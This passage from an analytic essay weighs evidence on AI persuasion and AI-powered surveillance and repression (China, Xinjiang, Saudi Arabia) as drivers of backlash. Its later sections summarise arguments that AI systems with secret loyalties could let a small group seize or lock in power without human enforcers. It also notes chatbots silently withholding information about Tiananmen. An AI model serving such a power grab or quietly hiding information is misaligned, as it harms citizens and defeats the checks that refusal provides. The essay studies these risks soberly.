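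The AI experiments fit this pattern. Trump supporters moved towards Harris, and people who read that ChatGPT was biased against their party still moved towards its position. Rand told AFP that the results contradict the common view that people ignore facts that conflict with their identities. The results also count against the idea that merely hearing a foreign argument makes people cling to their own beliefs.

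But most of the backlash in earlier centuries was not a response to evidence. The legislators who banned German from Ohio's schools took something away from German-Americans and marked them as suspect, without trying to convince anybody of anything. In Kenya, a Kikuyu father could have accepted the missionaries' claim that uncut women had safer births and still have left a church that made him sign a pledge, because he was reacting to a threat to his daughter's standing and perhaps to his land.

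People also reacted together. The men of Mahiga, for example, left their church as a group two years after they first heard the new rule. In a survey experiment, by contrast, participants read a message alone and answer a few minutes later, before any neighbour has told them what it means or what a loyal person would do about it.

Averages can also hide a minority that matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign moves 95% of a population 6 points towards the hegemon and 5% of it 20 points away. The average shift is

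(0.95 × 6) − (0.05 × 20) = 4.7 points towards the hegemon.

An experiment would report successful persuasion even though, in a country of 20 million adults, a million people would have become much more hostile. That is far more people than most revolts have needed. Coppock's comparisons of groups would reveal this minority if its members shared a trait the researchers had measured, such as party or religion, but might miss it otherwise.

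Coppock's evidence gives good reason to expect little backlash against arguments, but it is a poor guide to how people react when arguments come with a penalty or an insult. The evidence applies best to a foreign AI that citizens choose to consult. An AI that they must use to see a doctor or pass an examination, and that corrects their views as it helps them, looks more like a mission school, so the evidence is less useful for predicting how they would react to it.

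### An experiment that would come closer

These experiments differ greatly from historical cases of backlash. The participants agreed to take part, and most were paid. They discussed policies, candidates and petitions, usually once, and the longest follow-up was ten months. Religious and national identities form over years, among relatives and neighbours. *Talk2AI* (2026) contains more than 30,000 conversational turns from repeated sessions, which is a step towards studying persuasion over time, but its participants still talked individually to a machine.

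A better experiment would assign whole towns at random and follow them for at least five years. Suppose a country's schools tried a foreign AI tutor with a mild slant on a question the country's citizens already dispute, such as how freely people should be able to criticise religion. One group of towns would have no tutor. In the second group, pupils could choose whether to use it. Pupils in the third would have to use it for one hour a week, and those in the fourth for five hours. In a random half of the towns in each group, the researchers would name the foreign sponsor from the start. In the other half, they would name it after a year, having obtained consent to the delay beforehand.

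Comparing the second group with the third would help separate the effect of compulsion from that of the slant. Comparing the third with the fourth would test proportionality, since under the strict version five hours should produce five times as much extra resistance as one. The researchers would ask pupils and parents about their attachment to their nation and religion, and would also count actions such as enrolling in religious classes or giving money to nationalist groups.

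The number of people needed helps to explain why nobody has done this. Suppose that answers about identity on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 points, about the size of the AI effect that persisted for five to ten months, researchers would need roughly 2,450 people in each group if everyone answered independently. But neighbours influence one another. With 50 people from each town and a correlation of just 0.05 between their answers, researchers would need 3.45 times as many people (1 + 49 × 0.05). That is about 8,450 people in 170 towns for each group, or 680 towns for all four groups.

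An ethics committee would also be right to refuse any serious attempt to turn children against their parents' religion, so even this experiment would test only mild pressure. A ministry already planning to introduce a foreign AI tutor could provide much of the same evidence by randomly choosing which districts get it first. Researchers could then see whether enrolment in religious classes rose earlier in those districts, as Sunday-school enrolment did among Lutherans after the ban on German.

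## Evidence on surveillance and repression by AI

Besides using AI to persuade people, a government could counter resistance through AI-powered repression, which means using AI to identify, monitor, censor or punish opponents. Surveillance only has to make people afraid to act on their views, whereas persuasion has to change those views. Such repression mainly affects two of the four conditions of resistance, organisation and opportunity, and it may well add to grievance. Nearly all the evidence concerns governments that watch their own citizens, so applying it to a foreign hegemon requires some care.

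### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether unrest in China leads local police to buy facial recognition, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. They used GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports worldwide, to identify 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. To track purchases, they searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for deals with 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI. About 28,000 of these contracts came from police and other public security bodies. In one of them, a city police department in Heilongjiang, in the north-east, ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

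Unrest and police purchases of facial recognition could rise together for reasons unrelated to political control. For example, a fast-growing city may have both more labour disputes and more money for equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared each prefecture (the level of government below the province) with itself over time, and controlled for national trends and for local income, population and government revenue. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

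They also used the weather as an instrument, much as Ritter and Conrad did with rainfall. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China on the same day. Police also bought more facial recognition after unrest due to the weather, and this estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Storms might affect purchases in other ways, such as by damaging the local economy, but the result held after adjustments for income and revenue. Weather without unrest elsewhere did not predict purchases.

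It is hard to tell whether AI surveillance technology reduces unrest, because police buy the most where there is the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues tested whether the same weather produced less unrest where police already owned more of the technology. In a prefecture with an average amount, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where police owned one standard deviation more of the technology, it raised unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. Where they had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the effect of weather fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, which suggests that identifying people matters more than filming them.

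Two checks support this interpretation. Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and other bodies outside public security had no clear effect on unrest, so the result is probably not due to well-run local governments that like new technology. The result also changed little after accounting for how many police each prefecture had hired. However, the purchases were not random, as the weather was, and a police force that invests heavily in facial recognition may also have better informants or a more determined commander. The estimate is also imprecise, and in two of its four versions it is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

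Fewer incidents do not show that people had fewer grievances. GDELT has no data on opinions, and a worker whose employer has withheld his wages still has a grievance if he is afraid to protest. Only about a quarter of the recorded unrest was protests, and the rest was public demands and threats, such as threats to boycott. Most of these incidents probably had little to do with religion or nationality. The researchers do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja says the results suggest that the technology is "effective in chilling unrest", which fairly describes what they measured.

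### Selling the equipment abroad

Repression also helped the companies that supplied the technology for it. According to *AI-tocracy*, firms produced about 49% more software, including software for commercial customers, in the two years after their first security contract in a place with recent unrest. They were also more likely to start exporting.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The two countries differed more in their buyers. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after allowing for its sales of other advanced technology. American sales did not favor autocracies and weak democracies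 in this way.

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance technology from China in years of unrest. Mature democracies were not, and unrest did not increase imports of other advanced technology from China. The purchases tended to coincide with a decline in the quality of elections. This does not prove that the cameras caused the decline, because a ruler who is already dismantling elections also has reason to buy them. The figures are based on deals that companies announced or journalists reported, and the researchers knew the value of only about 5% of them. American firms may publicize their sales to autocrats less, but comparisons that left out the United States gave similar results.

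These sales spread a method of control, but it is less clear that they spread values. A government that chooses to buy a Chinese system is emulating China, but its citizens may experience it as imposed on them. If they connect the system with China, opposition to their own ruler could become opposition to China, as opposition to the Shah in Iran became opposition to the United States.

### Xinjiang

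Xinjiang, in China's north-west, is the closest example of AI-powered repression directed at a religious and national identity. Most of its roughly 12 million Uyghurs are Muslims who speak a Turkic language. The main analysis in *AI-tocracy* is a poor guide to the region because it excludes contracts issued by provincial governments, which make up almost 40% of Xinjiang's security contracts for AI.

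The best evidence on how the system worked comes from its software and from leaked documents. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch took apart a phone app that police used to send information to a central database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform combined this information with data from checkpoints, cameras and phones, and flagged people for officers to investigate. Reasons for suspicion included using an unusual amount of electricity, avoiding neighbours, enthusiastically collecting money for a mosque, and having any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp and VPNs (software that gets round internet blocks).

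According to a police bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the Chinese government called education and training, and criminally detained another 706. The government says the camps were vocational centres, that everyone had graduated by the end of 2019, and that the campaign stopped terrorism. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

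AI was only part of this system. Human Rights Watch found that many of the platform's rules were simple. For example, police were supposed to investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else. The campaign also needed many people. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who study Chinese policy towards minorities, counted about 100,000 advertisements for security jobs in Xinjiang in the year to mid-2017. The government also sent about a million officials to stay regularly in local homes.

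More recent reports suggest that Chinese officials want to use newer kinds of AI. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned an account probably linked to a Chinese government body. The user had asked ChatGPT to help with a proposal for a tool that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of Uyghurs' movements. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone built the tool. That December the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that Chinese institutions were developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, partly to monitor public opinion.

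Very little is known about how surveillance and repression in Xinjiang have affected Uyghur identity. No large-scale violence has been reported there for years, and public religious practice has shrunk. But independent researchers cannot survey people in the region, and Uyghurs who tell visiting journalists that they are content may be speaking in front of officials. Uyghurs abroad have opened weekend schools to teach their children the language, which suggests a strong attachment to their identity, but people who have left are not a random sample. Regional identity in eastern Lorraine outlasted decades of repression, so a quiet decade in Xinjiang would not show that Uyghur identity had faded.

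The Bisin-Verdier model suggests one reason why Xinjiang could turn out differently from Ohio, where nobody monitored what German-American parents taught at home. In the earlier example, a child of strongly attached parents has an 83% chance of keeping the identity when only 10% of people outside the home share it. If surveillance or detention stops the parents from teaching it at all, the chance falls to 10%, however much they care, because the child can then pick it up only from others. Boarding schools that teach in Mandarin can have the same effect. This is only what the model implies, and it leaves out what the children remember or later learn about what happened to their parents.

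It is also disputed whether the repression provoked violence or responded to it. Riots in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, and Uyghur attackers killed 31 people at Kunming railway station, far outside Xinjiang, in 2014. The government presents its campaign as a response to violence, while many Uyghurs trace the violence to earlier restrictions on their religion and to Han Chinese migration.

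### When China blocked Instagram

Digital repression has sometimes backfired. On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. The political scientists Will Hobbs and Margaret Roberts tracked what its users did next, mainly through posts tagged with a location.

About 53% of the mainland users in the sample kept using the blocked service, which required a VPN. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. A VPN also let people reach sites that China had blocked for years. New Twitter accounts from the mainland rose to at least six times the usual number, and views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages jumped, including pages on the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square.

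Most of the new Twitter users were not looking for politics. Nearly 80% of the accounts they first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. But by their second day, they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Among people who had joined in the week after the block, about three times as many discussed the dissident Liu Xiaobo's death in 2017 as normal sign-up numbers would have predicted.

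Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from backlash as defined here because people wanted their photographs back and came across censored political content by accident. The data do not show that the block itself made them angrier with the government. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, found a similar effect during the pandemic, when people looking for news of the crisis came across unrelated information that could damage the regime.

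A gateway effect is most likely when a block is sudden, the blocked site has no good substitute and the government seldom punishes people for evading the block. Governments can learn from this. China made VPNs harder to use in the months after it blocked Instagram, though perhaps for other reasons. In an interview with Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Roberts explains that obvious censorship draws attention to what the government is hiding, whereas making information slightly harder to find works well because most internet users are impatient. AI is well suited to this subtler method. When a chatbot gives a bland answer about Tiananmen, the user sees no error page and may never realize that information is missing.

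### Arrests in Saudi Arabia

Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, studied imprisonment, a harsher kind of repression. They identified well-known Saudis whom the government had imprisoned between 2010 and 2017 in connection with their online activity, including Sunni and Shia clerics, women's rights activists and judicial reformers. They collected more than 300 million tweets by 36 of these people, their followers and comparable critics who stayed free. Arabic speakers rated samples of the tweets as critical or supportive of the regime.

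Imprisonment reduced the prisoners' public criticism of the regime. On a scale from −1 (critical) to 1 (supportive), their tweets about the regime averaged about −0.7 in the month before arrest and 0.15 in the month after release. A year later they were critical again, but less so than before their arrest, and their already rare calls for protest had almost stopped.

The prisoners' followers, by contrast, became more critical of the monarchy, the religious authorities and government policy, and more of them called for political change, including a constitutional monarchy or democracy. Pan and Siegel found this in a sample of about 30,000 people who had replied to, mentioned or retweeted the prisoners both before and after the arrests. The arrests also drew more public attention to the prisoners and their causes, and did not deter other prominent critics.

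Repression seemed to work on the prisoners but to backfire among the followers, so studying only one group would give a misleading result. The followers became more opposed to the regime, which is closer to backlash than anything in the Instagram study. But they criticised it on Twitter rather than in the street, where Saudi police quickly break up any protest.

Pan and Siegel expect this pattern where repression is public, where seeing a leader arrested does not make followers feel more at risk, and where the state lacks fine-grained control over the internet. AI could change the last two conditions. A government that employs human readers has to concentrate on famous critics, but software can search millions of accounts and help identify the owners of anonymous ones. If the police started arresting followers, the followers might behave more like the prisoners.

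Saudi courts have since moved in that direction, whether or not AI was involved. Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* reports that users have received prison sentences of several decades for social media posts, and that one man received a death sentence. The man, Mohammed al-Ghamdi, was a retired teacher with about ten followers. An appeals court overturned his death sentence in 2024, and he then received 30 years in prison. Repeating the original study for these later years would test whether the backlash survives once ordinary users are at risk, though the data would include few tweets from people who had become too frightened to post.

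### Hidden dissent

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran argues that a frightened society can look calm for years and then revolt within weeks because of preference falsification, the misrepresentation of one's wishes under social or political pressure. People who privately hate a regime may praise it in public and mistake each other's praise for sincerity. Each person shows their real views only after enough others have, and how many is enough varies from person to person. Pan and Siegel used Kuran's idea when they compared public tweets with private Google searches.

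In a hypothetical village of ten people, everyone wants the governor gone. One person will protest alone, another will protest if one person already is, a third if two are, and so on up to the last, who waits for the other nine. Once the first person protests, the others join one by one until all ten are protesting. The table shows how surveillance can affect this village, and adds a second village whose people are content.

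| Invented village | Number of others each person waits for | People who protest |
|---|---|---|
| Unhappy, no surveillance | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Unhappy, one person frightened | 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3 |
| Unhappy, everyone slightly frightened | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0 |
| Content | 10 for everyone, so nobody ever joins | 0 |

In the second row, a police visit has persuaded one villager to wait for four others to join instead of three. The protest stops at three people because nobody is willing to be the fourth. A government that could identify this villager would need to frighten very few people. Facial recognition may help by showing the police who joins early and who brings others. In the third row, everyone waits for one more person than before, so nobody starts.

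The governor cannot tell the third village from the fourth, since neither has any protesters. Suppose the cameras fail for a day, and everyone in both villages now needs to see one fewer person protesting before joining in. All ten people in the unhappy village protest, and nobody in the contented one does. Surveillance prevented protests while it worked, including the small ones that would have warned the governor of a larger one.

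The example also shows that resistance need not be proportional to imposition. All ten people in the unhappy village oppose the governor equally in every row, but the number who protest is ten, three or none. If protest follows an inverted U, rising with repression and then falling as fear takes over, cheap surveillance could push people past the peak without the cost of a larger army.

AI might solve a governor's problem of not knowing what people think, because their searches, private messages and purchases can reveal what they don't say in public. But people who know that the government reads their messages have a reason to misrepresent their views there too. Better data also does not guarantee better judgement. Israel watched Gaza more closely than almost any government watches a neighbouring territory. *The New York Times* reported that Israeli officers had obtained a Hamas attack plan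 more than a year before 7 October 2023 but thought Hamas was incapable of carrying it out.

### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

A cascade of protests usually succeeds only if the ruler's forces hold back or change sides. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the East German police let them pass. The Shah's last government fell in February 1979 when the army declared itself neutral. Foreign rulers who recruit local soldiers have been especially exposed to this danger, as Britain was when the Bengal Army mutinied in 1857.

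Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. Even a dictator needs thousands of soldiers, police and officials to carry out his orders, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a small group could take or hold power without their cooperation. The group might build systems that openly obey one leader, or give them secret loyalties. The paper is mainly about coups, including in established democracies, but the same reasoning applies to a government facing a nationalist or religious uprising.

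An invented example shows how much refusal can matter. Suppose a crackdown requires five commanders to obey, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all five obey is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Replacing three of them with machines that always obey raises the chance to 81%, and replacing all five raises it to 100%. Real commanders watch one another, so they are more likely to obey or refuse together. This makes it more likely that all five refuse than if they decided independently, which gives a nervous ruler even more reason to replace them.

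*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, extends the argument to how long such a regime could last. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at practically all intellectual work. Regimes normally end because leaders die, successors want different things, subjects revolt or rivals conquer them. A regime run by AGI could store a detailed record of its founders' values, keep many copies to correct errors, and use AI systems that neither age nor change their goals to interpret and enforce it. Finnveden and colleagues think such a regime could survive for millions of years or much longer if it also had no rival strong enough to overthrow it. Backlash would then no longer limit the spread of a dominant power's values, because angry people could no longer resist effectively.

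### Objections, and the need for local partners

So far, AI has changed what enforcers do more than it has reduced the need for them. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks and fewer on patrol. This is the most direct evidence that AI can replace enforcers, but people still had to read the results and make the arrests. Xinjiang hired tens of thousands of police while it was installing its cameras. Davidson and colleagues' argument concerns much more capable systems, so present-day evidence can neither confirm nor refute it.

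The power to refuse orders might also move from soldiers to other people instead of disappearing. Engineers, data-centre staff and chip suppliers would matter more than infantry, and a few of them could do more damage than a mutinous regiment. But there are far fewer of them, so a ruler could pay them well and watch them closely. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to obey the law and reject orders that would help someone seize power. This would protect people only if the ruler could not retrain the systems.

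Finnveden and colleagues argue that a lasting regime would be technically possible, but this doesn't show that one is likely. Their argument depends on a degree of supremacy that no hegemon has ever had. As long as rival powers exist, they can supply dissidents with money, secure communications and AI of their own. Rulers also remain vulnerable to strikes like the one that stopped Iran's oil industry in 1978, at least until machines can do the strikers' work.

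A foreign hegemon rarely controls the police, identity records or phone networks of the countries it wants to influence, so it needs a local government to share the data and send officers to people's homes. Britain relied on chiefs and elders in Kenya, and MacArthur relied on the emperor in Japan. AI can replace some of what these partners provided. With good translation software and intercepted messages, a hegemon can learn what people in a village are saying without an interpreter. It still needs local partners to act on what it learns, unless it is willing to occupy the country.

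When a partner government collapses, its surveillance tools can fall into enemy hands, as happened in Afghanistan. American forces and the Afghan government they supported spent years collecting fingerprints, iris scans and photographs to identify insurgents. This did not keep Afghan soldiers at their posts in August 2021, when the Taliban took Kabul almost without a fight. The Taliban captured some of the American scanning devices, and Human Rights Watch later warned that they could use the government's biometric records against people who had worked with the Americans. The system was much less advanced than today's AI, but recognizing insurgents better would not have given Afghan soldiers a reason to fight.

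Local partners also have their own aims, so a government that receives surveillance AI from a dominant power may use it first against domestic rivals, including people who share the dominant power's values, such as liberal lawyers or journalists. If the government later quarrels with its supplier, it can use the same system against people friendly to the supplier.
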